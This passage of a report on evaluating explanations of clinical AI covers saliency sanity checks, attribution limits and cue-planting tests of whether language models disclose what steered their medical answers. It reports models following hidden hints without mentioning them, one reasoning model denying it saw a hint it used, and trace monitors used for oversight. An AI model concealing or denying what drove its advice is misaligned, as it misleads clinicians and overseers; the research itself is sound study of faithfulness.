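A counterfactual also comes closer to showing a trade-off, because it gives a distance in real units. Two counterfactuals for the same patient can give an exchange rate, as with lactate and age in the 58-year-old man's MICAPS score. For the patient who firmly refuses a treatment of the greatest benefit, the counterfactual is that the software would have recommended treatment if the strength of the refusal had been below about 0.86. Benefit alone has no counterfactual, because it is already at its maximum.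 A patient who learned both facts would know that the score lets a strong refusal veto treatment, which neither column of Shapley values shows.

The main limitation is that there are usually many valid counterfactuals. The man with fast breathing scored 37 on MICAPS, against a threshold of 35, and each of his six items was worth at least 3 points. Removing any one item would cancel the flag, so he has six one-step explanations and somebody has to choose which he hears. An explanation that cites his lactate might lead his doctor to repeat the blood test, while one that cites his being male might lead him to complain. Some counterfactuals also describe changes that no patient could undergo, such as being three years older today. These are no use as medical advice, but they are good grounds for questioning the rule.

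Counterfactuals and attributions, like weights, do not predict the effect of treating the patient. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models* gives this warning about its own SHAP values for live births after fertility treatment, but still proposes using them to counsel patients, who could easily mistake them for predicted treatment effects.

For an ECG, a second model has to generate the altered trace. Arends and colleagues put attribution maps at level 1 on a 0-to-5 scale of explainability. They think counterfactuals of this kind might reach level 2 or 3 by showing, for example, that a shorter PR interval raises the model's confidence that the rhythm is normal. They did not test any, and they note that the result is only as reliable as the model that generates the traces.

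### Scrambling the model

An explanation of a model should change when the model's learned weights are destroyed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heat maps before and after. They also retrained networks on shuffled labels. Grad-CAM and plain gradients (the slope of the output with respect to each pixel) passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced nearly the same maps however much of the network was random. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any learning. With some of the remaining methods, the shape of a bird stayed visible long after the weights had become meaningless, so looking at the map was a poor way to judge it.

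An eye clinic might be reassured by a saliency map that neatly marks the optic nerve, even if the map would look much the same had the network learned nothing about glaucoma. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* compared maps from glaucoma networks trained on correct labels with maps from networks trained on shuffled labels. For two saliency methods, the median correlation between the maps was around 0.5 or more on some networks, and the study discarded both methods.

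*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the test's result depends on the images used. If a picture contains one obvious object, a trained network and one with random weights may both respond to it. Guided backpropagation passed when the test used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. A hospital should therefore want the test done on data like its own.

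Arends and colleagues ran this test on 12 attribution methods for ECGs, using networks trained on more than 870,000 recordings. When they randomised a network that detects atrial fibrillation, the correlation between the new and original maps fell for every method, but it never reached zero for plain gradients, a smoothed version called SmoothGrad, or guided backpropagation. Plain gradients had passed the test in 2018, which is another reason not to rely on a pass from a different field.

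### Comparing methods

If two methods explain the same output differently, the user has to decide which to believe. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often encountered such disagreements. They then compared six methods on tables, text and images. For a network that predicts reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the factors in roughly opposite orders. LIME and a version of SHAP, however, agreed well on images, with a rank correlation of 0.90. When practitioners were shown conflicting explanations, 86% of their responses either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do.

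Results on clinical models vary just as widely. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* found rank correlations of at most 0.11 among SHAP, LIME and a third method. In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, SHAP and LIME shared one to four of their top five factors, depending on the model and disease stage. In *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis*, they agreed on the top three, which the paper presents as strong evidence that these are the core predictors regardless of the method.

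Agreement between methods doesn't prove that they are right, because they may agree when they do similar calculations. In the ECG study, the highest correlation within one family of methods was 0.96, between two that are closely related mathematically, while agreement between families was uniformly low. Methods can also disagree without any of them being wrong. The slopes and the Shapley values of the treatment score give quite different numbers for refusal, but all of them are correct for the same model because they measure different things.

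Ward staff would usually not notice the problem. The screen might show lactate as the leading reason for an alarm, without showing that another method would have put age first. Agreement between two methods doesn't establish which quantity the explanation measures or why it suits the decision that staff have to make, so a buyer can ask the maker about both.

### Changing the patient slightly

Two almost identical patients should normally get almost the same explanation. However, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) shows a model for which people of the same or nearly the same age get SHAP values for age with opposite signs. A hospital using such a model might tell a 66-year-old that her age had raised her risk and a 67-year-old that hers had lowered it. Explanations of image models have a similar weakness. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*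 (2026), a study of breast MRI, cites earlier work in which changes too small to see altered the heat map. LIME can even give different explanations for the same patient on two runs, because it picks the altered copies of the patient's data at random.

But some jumps in an explanation are faithful, because the model's score jumps too. An explanation that smoothed over the MICAPS cut-off for lactate, for example, would be wrong. *We Need Explanation Cards* makes the general point that SHAP values are guaranteed to be stable only if the model is. Testers should therefore track changes in the score as well as in the explanation. If the explanation flips while the score hardly moves, staff shouldn't use that explanation to tell a patient why she got her score.

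Retraining can also change the explanation. Arends and colleagues trained each ECG network ten times from different random starting points. The correlation between the resulting maps averaged 0.82 for SmoothGrad and 0.29 for Guided Grad-CAM, with most methods in between, even though the networks were about equally accurate. The maps may still be faithful, because equally accurate networks can rely on different features (the Rashomon effect). In *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data*, LIME's coefficient for one patient's age in a lung cancer model was 0.15 after training on balanced data and 0.01 after training on the original data, in which cancer was rarer. Those are two different models, so LIME may have described both correctly.

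*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, claims to prove that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of factors from a single model can be faithful, stable and complete at once. It reports that the top factor changed from one trained model to another in 68% of 77 public datasets. If that holds for clinical data, a routine software update could change the reasons staff see for a patient's score without affecting the tool's accuracy.

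### Predicting the effect of a change

Someone who wants to know how a model trades one factor off against another needs an explanation that predicts what the model will do when a factor changes. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some of the most popular methods cannot guarantee this. Its main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus the average output for the baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each factor, each factor gets the attribution it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up slopes along a path from the baseline to the patient.

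The theorem also has conditions on the data and the model. The factor must be able to vary around the patient's value, and the baseline must include values outside the range the user is asking about. The family of possible models must be rich enough to include functions that do anything the user might suspect near the patient and consist of straight pieces further away. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. Under these conditions, a user who sees only the attribution and has to decide between two accounts of the model's behaviour near the patient, such as "the score rises with lactate" and "the score falls with lactate", faces the limit

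specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity and specificity are the worst-case chances of being right under each account. Tossing a coin does equally well.

A factor's attribution may not show how the score would change if the factor changed. Suppose two invented models use lactate as their only input, the patient's lactate is 4 mmol/L, and the baseline is 1. A complete attribution method must give lactate the whole difference between the scores at those two values. The first model's score rises by 0.4 per mmol/L. The second's rises by 0.7 per mmol/L up to a lactate of 3, then falls by 0.2 per mmol/L. Lactate's attribution is +1.2 in both, but if the patient's lactate rises to 4.5, the first score goes up and the second goes down. A doctor who sees only "+1.2" can't tell which will happen. An attribution of zero can also mislead. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*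 (2026) constructs models in which SHAP assigns zero to a factor that matters to the prediction.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show that every SHAP value on a ward is misleading. For a linear model, users can work out the effects of a change exactly. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on neural networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, none of them from patients. SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted whether raising a factor would raise the output about as well as guessing. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

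Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down the kinds of model that could have produced it. By that standard, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees in general, and gradients and single counterfactuals are uninformative about smooth functions in general. The paper also derives conditions under which explanations become informative, and its results for trees may not carry over to eCARTv5, which adds up many small trees. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) finds that attribution can fail even for very simple functions if they contain one group of correlated factors, and suggests scoring the group as a whole. At the hospital where doctors' suspicion of sepsis and blood cultures always go together, the pair would get a single score.

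The nearest clinical test comes from the ECG study, in which Arends and colleagues replaced the points that each method ranked highest, 1% of the trace at a time, up to 30%. The networks started with an area under the curve above 0.95. When SmoothGrad ranked the points, the area fell to about 0.50, which is chance. When Grad-CAM ranked them, it was still 0.92. SmoothGrad had partly failed the scrambling test and Grad-CAM had passed it, so neither test would have been enough alone. A Grad-CAM map on these traces would have directed a cardiologist to parts of the heartbeat that mattered little to the network's performance.

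Bilodeau and colleagues' own remedy is to run the model repeatedly with different inputs. They work out how many runs it takes to discover whether the output is sensitive to a factor. If the output changes by more than ε somewhere within a range δ, and its slope never exceeds *L*, then *n* runs at random points detect the change with probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / *L*δ)ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. To find out whether a 5% change in one factor can move the output by more than 1%, with a maximum slope of 1, five runs are enough for a 92% chance. Ten factors that vary together need roughly 20,000. A trade-off involves only two factors, so a hospital that can enter invented patients can usually plot it directly and has little need to infer it from an attribution.

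### What attributions are still good for

A heat map that passes the scrambling test may still not help users spot mistakes. Chapagai and colleagues tested two X-ray networks at the hospital that supplied the training data, at Stanford, and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false, so a warning sign would have been useful. Both networks' maps passed the scrambling test. The team then measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, because a wrong finding might come from the wrong part of the image.

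The map mostly did not separate false findings from true ones, since both usually came from strong evidence inside the chest. Adding it to an error detector based on the network's own confidence never raised the detector's area under the curve by more than 0.011. For one network, adding the map made a detector tuned at the original hospital perform worse in Hanoi, because findings with more concentrated maps were more often right in Hanoi but had been slightly more often wrong at the original hospital. Keeping only the more confident half of that network's findings in Hanoi cut the share of false ones from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps cut it only to 50%. The study looked at just one property of the maps and no radiologists took part, so it can't show how staff would use them.

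The case for attributions is stronger in debugging and audit, where a false lead wastes an engineer's afternoon but does not affect a patient's treatment. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks. Attributions can also help monitor a model before the true outcomes are known, and *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data* tracks their distribution for this purpose. Chapagai and colleagues agree that a shift in heat maps could reveal a change in the patients or the images, although in their data it did not show whether the decisions had become less reliable.

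*Machine Learning–Based Detection of Prophylactic Indication Mentions for Stress-Related Mucosal Disease* describes an audit of this kind. The software searches Chinese clinical notes for a recorded reason to give drugs that prevent stress ulcers. The developers used SHAP to list the ten most influential terms and compared them with the clinical guideline. Most, such as "bleeding" and "anticoagulation", had at least an indirect connection to it. The developers marked one term, "meniscus injury" (torn knee cartilage), as a possible artefact. SHAP cannot establish that the model is wrong to use that term, or how much it matters for a particular patient. But an auditor can use the list to choose which words to delete from the notes before running the software again.

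## Testing explanations written by language models

The developers of the stress-ulcer software needed SHAP to find out which words it relied on. A doctor can ask a language model, a program trained to continue text, for its reasons and get them in full sentences. But the model produces those reasons the same way it produces the advice, one likely word after another, and nothing in that process guarantees that they are what determined the advice.

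A large language model is a neural network with billions of weights, and nobody assigned a clinical meaning to any of them, so inspecting them does little to explain an output. The model's written reasons are often the only explanation a clinician gets.

Many recent models also write out long working, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before the response that the user reads. A model generates each word from all the text so far, so the trace can affect the answer, whereas a SHAP chart is drawn afterwards and cannot. This makes a trace more promising than a list of numerical attributions, but it can still omit factors that influenced the answer.

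### What the tools show a clinician

Doctors already use language models on a large scale. OpenEvidence, an American service that answers clinical questions from published research, had 703,265 active users in June 2026, up from 355 in January 2024, according to a JAMA study described in TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* The company supplied the data, and three of the study's authors work for it. About a third of physicians' queries were about treatment and management, and 14% were about diagnosis. About 70% of surgeons' queries were on non-surgical topics, so many users are reading explanations in fields where they are less likely to notice a bad one.

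Mint's *OpenEvidence becomes go-to AI assistant for nearly 65% of US doctors* explains that OpenEvidence summarises studies and guidelines and links to them. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence adds real-time evidence quality grading to AI* reports that it now also grades each cited paper from A, for rigorous systematic reviews, to D, which can mean animal data. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare* describes a product for hospitals that gives each source's title, journal, authors and date. Its listed uses include reasoning through differentials (the possible diagnoses for a patient). An optional plugin lets it read charts in Epic's record system. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians* describes a version for individual doctors that can also write longer research reports with citations.

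Much of the evidence on the quality of the advice comes from the companies or from benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). TechTarget reports that, according to OpenAI, physicians tested 6,924 conversations before the release of ChatGPT for Clinicians and rated 99.6% of responses safe and accurate. A June 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* found that general models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 could outperform OpenEvidence on several medical benchmarks. OpenEvidence replied that the benchmarks were unsuitable and that the study did not account for data contamination, which can occur when a model has seen test questions in training. None of these results shows whether the reasons a model gives a doctor are the ones that produced its advice.

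### Sound, supported and faithful

Suppose a doctor asks such a tool which anticoagulant to give a 74-year-old woman with newly diagnosed atrial fibrillation. Her chart contains a line from a consultant who "would lean towards rivaroxaban". The tool recommends rivaroxaban. Its explanation is that one tablet a day is easy to remember and that a large trial, which it links to, found that the drug prevented strokes about as well as warfarin. If the doctor removes the consultant's line and asks again, the tool recommends apixaban. Its explanation is now that a different large trial, also linked, found that apixaban caused less bleeding than warfarin.

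Both answers are medically reasonable, and both papers support the sentences that cite them. But neither explanation is faithful, because the consultant's line determined which of the two drugs the tool recommended, and both explanations left it out. The doctor may think she has an independent second opinion, when the tool has repeated the consultant's opinion and added references.

Someone with the relevant expertise has to read the reasons to check whether they are sound, even when the answer is correct. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* points out that a model can reach the right diagnosis without giving evidence from guidelines or considering a full range of alternatives.

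To check a citation, the doctor has to open the paper and see whether it supports the claim for patients like hers. Mint reports that some doctors told NBC News they routinely do this. According to the same report, OpenEvidence can overstate the conclusions of limited studies. A grade of A to D doesn't remove that risk, because a tool can also misreport an excellent paper. In OpenAI's own citation test, three physicians each specified the right sources for 355 examples, and ChatGPT for Clinicians cited those sources more often than human physicians did. This suggests that the tool is good at finding the expected papers, but doesn't show that each sentence follows from the paper it cites. Citations give a clinician something to review, as FDA's fourth criterion requires, but they are evidence for the advice and may have had no part in producing it.

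The word "faithfulness" can mislead a buyer. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* uses it to mean agreement with source material. Giving the model documents to consult raised its average score from 3.7 to 4.5. The rivaroxaban answer could score highly on that measure.

### Planting a cue

The usual test of faithfulness is a controlled version of what the doctor did with the consultant's line. The tester first puts a set of cases to the model and records its answers. The tester then adds a cue that should not matter, such as "a professor thinks the answer is C", always pointing to an answer the model did not give the first time. Where the answer switches to the one in the cue, the tester reads the explanation to see whether it mentions the cue. The result is

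disclosure rate = (answers that followed the cue and mentioned it) / (all answers that followed the cue)

Suppose a hospital tries this on 200 vignettes (short case descriptions). The cue changes 40 answers, and 10 of the explanations for those answers mention it, so the disclosure rate is 25%. In the other 30 cases, 15% of all vignettes, the answer changes but the explanation doesn't mention the cue. With only 40 changed answers, the true disclosure rate could plausibly be from about 14% to 40%.

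The hospital should also run the 200 vignettes a second time without any cue, because language models can give different answers to the same question. If 8 answers switch to the relevant option in this second run, some of the 40 switches probably had nothing to do with the cue, and the explanations for those answers did not need to mention it.

It is hard to decide what counts as mentioning a cue. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched for keywords, including common words such as "source" and "pattern", which could appear in an explanation for other reasons. Young also cites a companion study in which changing the scoring method alone changed measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points. An explanation can also mention a cue that had no effect on the answer, for example when the model compares its finished answer with the professor's.

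The test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023), which showed that features of a prompt, such as the position of the correct option in a set of worked examples, could steer a model's answers without appearing in its explanations. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied the method to models that write reasoning traces, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and found that these also often left out the hints they had used. Later papers differ on how often the models disclosed the hints. Young gives rates as low as 25% for some kinds of hint, while *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) says the rates were often below 20%.

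A model may answer falsely when asked whether a cue influenced it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier work in which reasoning models used a hint in a question to answer it but denied seeing any hint.

### Results on medical questions

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Without hints, the models got between 86% and 92% right. When the researchers added a hint stating that a wrong option was correct, ChatGPT chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in 51% of cases, but Claude still followed it about as often as the other two models, which almost never mentioned it.

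The same study found almost no effect from a subtler cue, similar to one Turpin and colleagues had used. The team showed each model three worked examples in which the correct answer was always B, then asked a question with a different correct answer. The models chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. This may mean that newer models are more robust, or that the exam questions were too easy for a weak cue to matter.

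A blunt hint at the end of a question is also an odd model of clinical work, because the person who typed it already knows it is there. A cue is more worrying when it is buried in a chart that the doctor hasn't read in full. Linzmayer and Elhadad give the example of a mistaken diagnosis that staff copy from one progress note to the next until it looks like confirmed history.

The researchers compared two kinds of false cue on 8,627 medical questions. One was a made-up clinical claim that supported a wrong option, and the other was a bare assertion that the wrong option was correct. They tested GPT-5.4, which shows users only its response, and two open models with visible reasoning traces, R1-14B and the larger OSS-120B. To test disclosure, they used a subset of 1,153 questions in which the cue had no stated source.

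| Model and cue | Answers that followed the cue | Responses that left the cue out | Followed the cue and left it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B, made-up claim | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| R1-14B, bare assertion | 73% | 73% | 64% |
| OSS-120B, made-up claim | 43% | 54% | 8% |
| OSS-120B, bare assertion | 62% | 93% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4, made-up claim | 21% | 52% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4, bare assertion | 49% | 87% | 53% |

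The first column covers all the questions and the other two cover the subset. The last column is the share of responses that left the cue out, multiplied by the share of those that had followed it. This figure is the most relevant to a clinician because it counts wrong answers that don't mention what caused them. Such answers made up more than half of the cases for every model when the cue was a bare assertion, but they were rare when it was a made-up claim, presumably because a model that relies on a false clinical finding states it as part of its argument. A doctor can check a stated finding against the patient, which she can't do with a consultant's hunch that the response never mentions.

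The effect also depended on the source of the cue. A bare assertion from an authority made GPT-5.4 choose the wrong option 71 percentage points more often, while one from a patient did so by only 4 points. Resistance to patients' claims may be useful when the claims are mistaken, but it is much less reassuring when the patient is right and the consultant is wrong.

The two open models' traces mentioned the cue far more often than their responses did, omitting it only 2% to 19% of the time. Young found a similar gap with general-knowledge and science questions. Twelve open models followed a misleading hint in 10,506 cases. In 55.4% of them, only the trace contained a keyword for the hint, while both the trace and the answer did in 32.4% and neither did in 11.8%. The share with a keyword only in the trace ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. When models followed a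 professor's supposed opinion, both the trace and the answer mentioned it in 58.8% of cases, a much higher rate than for most other hints.

### Whether the reasoning affects the answer

The cue test can't show whether the reasons a model does give affected its answer. One way to test this is to change a clinical fact and see whether the reasoning changes too. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this with a question about preventing acute mountain sickness. When they changed "acute" to "chronic", Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form and named the same drug.

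Researchers edited ages, sexes, negations and words for severity in questions given to 11 open models. In 72.9% of cases, the new reasoning did not mention the change and the answer stayed the same. Two clinicians reviewed a sample of 197 edited questions and found that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them, so an unchanged answer was usually not a mistake. The concern is that the reasoning did not reflect the new fact at all. The 72.9% rate fell to 51% for a small version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained for reasoning. Most of the models were also small and fairly old, so current commercial systems may do better.

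Xu and colleagues also damaged the reasoning, for example by deleting a step, and had the models continue from the damaged version. Accuracy barely changed for most of the 14 models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it doesn't determine the answer. They say this is a weaker charge than unfaithfulness, which also requires the reasoning to misdescribe what did determine the answer.

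Afolabi and colleagues tried something similar with commercial models. Each step of an explanation had to quote a phrase from the question, and the team blanked out those phrases one at a time. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes this as the closest thing yet to a faithfulness test for clinical reasoning, but notes its small scale and reliance on multiple-choice questions. The low rate is weak evidence that the explanations were unfaithful, because a good exam question often contains several clues to the same diagnosis, and a careful doctor missing one of them would usually give the same answer.

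Deletions slightly lowered average accuracy for all three models, so overall they spoiled more answers than they corrected. The team reports that deletions corrected answers at a higher rate than they spoiled them, but the correction rate covers only the questions a model had originally got wrong, which for ChatGPT were 8 out of 100.

Linzmayer and Elhadad found a case where a false cue clearly influenced a model's answers through its reasoning, even though the reasoning never mentioned the cue. They took 40 reasoning traces in which R1-14B had followed such a cue, cut them off at various points, and attached each partial trace to the same question without the cue. The model still tended to reach the wrong answer. The chance of this passed 50% about a third of the way through a typical trace for made-up claims, and nearly three quarters of the way through for bare assertions.

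A model can therefore react to an outside cue without depending on its own reasoning, or the reverse. *Position, Not Provenance* (Basu, 2026) makes this distinction for medical models that read images. It proposes editing a clinical detail in the model's own reasoning, feeding the edited reasoning back to the model, and checking whether the answer changes accordingly.

### When an explanation is merely incomplete

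Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the cue test confuses incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. A model's calculation involves so many influences at once that any explanation short enough to read must leave most of them out. When the researchers repeated the test with three small models on general questions, it labelled at least 80% of the explanations unfaithful. Other tests often gave different results. In one, they checked whether a step in an explanation mattered by making the model unlearn it and seeing whether the model's answer changed. For one model, at least half of the explanations that could be tested contained a step that mattered.

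The researchers also asked for many explanations of the same answer. If each explanation independently had a 25% chance of mentioning the cue, at least one of four would mention it 68% of the time. When the cue was a professor's opinion, at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it nearly 90% of the time for one model, but less than 50% of the time for the other two. When the cue was a marker in the formatting, asking for more explanations hardly raised the chance that any would mention it.

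Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out a cue does not make the rest of an explanation false. The rivaroxaban answer may have depended on the once-daily tablet as well as on the consultant. But a doctor normally reads one explanation rather than sixteen, and an omission matters more to her when the missing factor would have changed her mind. For her purposes, an explanation that leaves out the consultant is inadequate, whatever it is called.

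### Checking advice with reasons that may be unfaithful

Reasons can be useful even if they had no effect on the model's answer. Suppose the woman with atrial fibrillation often forgets her evening tablets. A drug she takes once a day is then a good choice for her, and her doctor can confirm this without knowing anything about the model. The written reasons justify the answer, even though they don't explain how the model reached it. The doctor can check the trial in the same way, by reading it herself.

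The weakness of this approach is that the model supplies reasons for the answer it has already given. The doctor sees a good case for rivaroxaban but not the equally good case for apixaban. She can partly correct for this by asking for the best argument for the alternative before she decides, but only if she knows what the alternatives are.

Access to the trace would help someone catch steered answers. Linzmayer and Elhadad had a second language model look for signs of outside influence, with a threshold that allowed false alarms on 5% of clean answers. When this model read OSS-120B's traces, it caught 46% of the steered answers, or 78% after the researchers described what to look for. It never caught more than 32% from responses alone. The 78% is probably too high, because the researchers wrote the description after studying the same data.

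Leading developers withhold the full trace from customers but use it themselves. Linzmayer and Elhadad note that OpenAI's August 2026 containment plan for its next model relies on monitors that read the trace and interrupt high-risk activity. A company can reasonably use traces as a warning system without believing they are complete, but a hospital that sees only the response does not have that warning system.

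A hospital can plant its own cues without access to the weights or the trace. It should test the product it intends to use and repeat the test after updates, because results vary so much between models. The cues should resemble what staff really write, such as a colleague's preference or an old diagnosis with a question mark, and should appear in the notes rather than at the end of the question. Until the results are in, a doctor who wants an independent second opinion should leave the first one out of her question, although the tool may still see it if it reads the chart.

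## Measuring whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

A clinician can read a faithful explanation and still make the wrong decision. Many studies would not detect this, because they ask clinicians how much they trust a tool or whether they like its explanations. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a survey of 97 clinicians who gave Grad-CAM heat maps high ratings for trust and ease of understanding. Such ratings would not have revealed how poorly Grad-CAM did in the heart-trace test by Arends and colleagues.

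### What to count

It is more useful to know how often clinicians follow the tool when it is right and how often they follow it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) takes appropriate reliance to mean the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. A doctor who accepts all the advice of an accurate tool will do well, but her reliance isn't appropriate, because she would accept its mistakes too.

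In a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a patient has pneumonia, a doctor who rejects advice is right exactly when the advice is wrong. Suppose adding an explanation raises acceptance of right advice from 70% to 85%, and of wrong advice from 50% to 65%. The table shows the results for 100 cases.

| | Tool right in 80: no explanation | Tool right in 80: explanation | Tool right in 50: no explanation | Tool right in 50: explanation |
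|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 56 | 68 | 35 | 42.5 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 10 | 7 | 25 | 17.5 |
| **Correct decisions** | **66** | **75** | **60** | **60** |
| Wrong advice accepted | 10 | 13 | 25 | 32.5 |

The explanation adds nine correct decisions and three harmful acceptances with the better tool, but only harmful acceptances with the worse one. If the tool is right in a share *p* of cases, correct decisions change by 15*p* − 15(1 − *p*) per 100 cases, which is negative whenever *p* is below one half. The doctors have become more willing to accept the tool's advice without getting better at spotting its mistakes. If they accepted all of the better tool's advice, they would get 80 cases right. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* uses the term "white box paradox" for the risk that persuasive explanations, even of incorrect advice, create unwarranted trust.

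A more selective explanation might raise acceptance of right advice only to 75% but cut acceptance of wrong advice to 35%. With the better tool, the result would be 73 correct decisions and 7 harmful acceptances. Whether this is better than 75 correct decisions and 13 harmful acceptances depends on how much worse it is to follow bad advice than to ignore good advice. Choosing the MICAPS threshold requires the same kind of value judgement.

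Another problem with counting agreement is that a doctor who agrees with the tool may have reached the same answer without it. Some researchers therefore record her answer before she sees the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes two measures that use this first answer. Relative AI-reliance is the rate at which she switches when her first answer is wrong and the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is the rate at which she keeps her first answer when it is right and the advice is wrong. Cases where her first answer matches the advice can't be used to measure reliance.

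### Heat maps on the wrong part of the X-ray

In a large trial published in *JAMA* in 2023 as *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. They expected biased models to lower accuracy and image-based explanations to partly restore it, according to the trial's registration, Veeva's *human algorithm interactions for acute respiratory failure diagnosis*.

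The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, each read nine vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were present. Two vignettes came without AI, six with a model's predictions, and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see predictions alone. They deliberately made some of the models systematically biased.

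Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in percentage points | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 | 76% |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 | 77% |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 | 62% |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 | 64% |

The explanations recovered only about two of the eleven points lost with the biased models, and Healthcare Dive reports that this difference was not statistically significant. Most of the loss was in specificity, so clinicians were diagnosing diseases their patients did not have.

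Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the explanations obvious, with the model focused entirely on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of low bone density in patients over 80. Yet the explanations in this trial made little difference to acceptance either way, whereas those in the worked example raised it across the board. One possible reason is that a heat map leaves the clinician to work out that a highlighted bone is a reason to distrust the prediction. The researchers acknowledged that other clinicians might have understood the explanations better than the ones they tested, and that a web survey differs from work on a ward.

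### Antidepressants and apartments

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) tested a tool much like the hypothetical antidepressant software described earlier. In the study, 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, saw 17 scenarios based on five invented patients. Five scenarios had no recommendation, and the other twelve had simulated recommendations, two-thirds of them right. Five experts had scored 24 antidepressants for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1), and each clinician's choice received the score for that drug.

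The clinicians averaged 0.357 on their own and 0.356 with the tool. They would have scored 0.667 by always taking its top recommendation, so they ignored much of its good advice. Right advice raised their score to 0.384, which was not a significant gain, while wrong advice significantly lowered it to 0.299.

The recommendations came with either no explanation or one of three kinds. When the advice was wrong, clinicians scored 0.298 with no explanation, 0.311 with a placebo that only mentioned the patient's diagnostic codes, 0.327 with prescribing rules of thumb, and 0.262 with a list of four facts from the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction. The list of facts is the closest to a feature attribution, and it was the only one that scored significantly below the 0.357 the clinicians managed alone. Testing whether attributions make bad advice more harmful requires comparing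 0.262 with the 0.298 for no explanation, and the confidence intervals for those two scores overlap widely. The study is therefore better evidence that explanations fail to protect clinicians from bad advice than that they make it more harmful.

Ratings of the tool would have been misleading. Clinicians who were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar with it at all. Yet clinicians rated the recommendations as more useful the more familiar they were with machine learning.

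Jabbour and Jacobs both tested post-hoc explanations, or imitations of them. A readable model might do better, because users can see its weights. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 3,800 members of the public who estimated the prices of New York apartments. Everyone got the same predictions from a linear regression, but the version they saw had either two factors or eight, and its weights were either shown or hidden.

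The two-factor model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, so one bathroom counted as much as 350 square feet. People who could see the weights were much better at predicting the model's output. In the first experiment, they said they were slightly more confident in the model, but they did not follow it any more closely on ordinary apartments. The researchers then showed everyone an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. People who saw the weights corrected this price less than people who did not.

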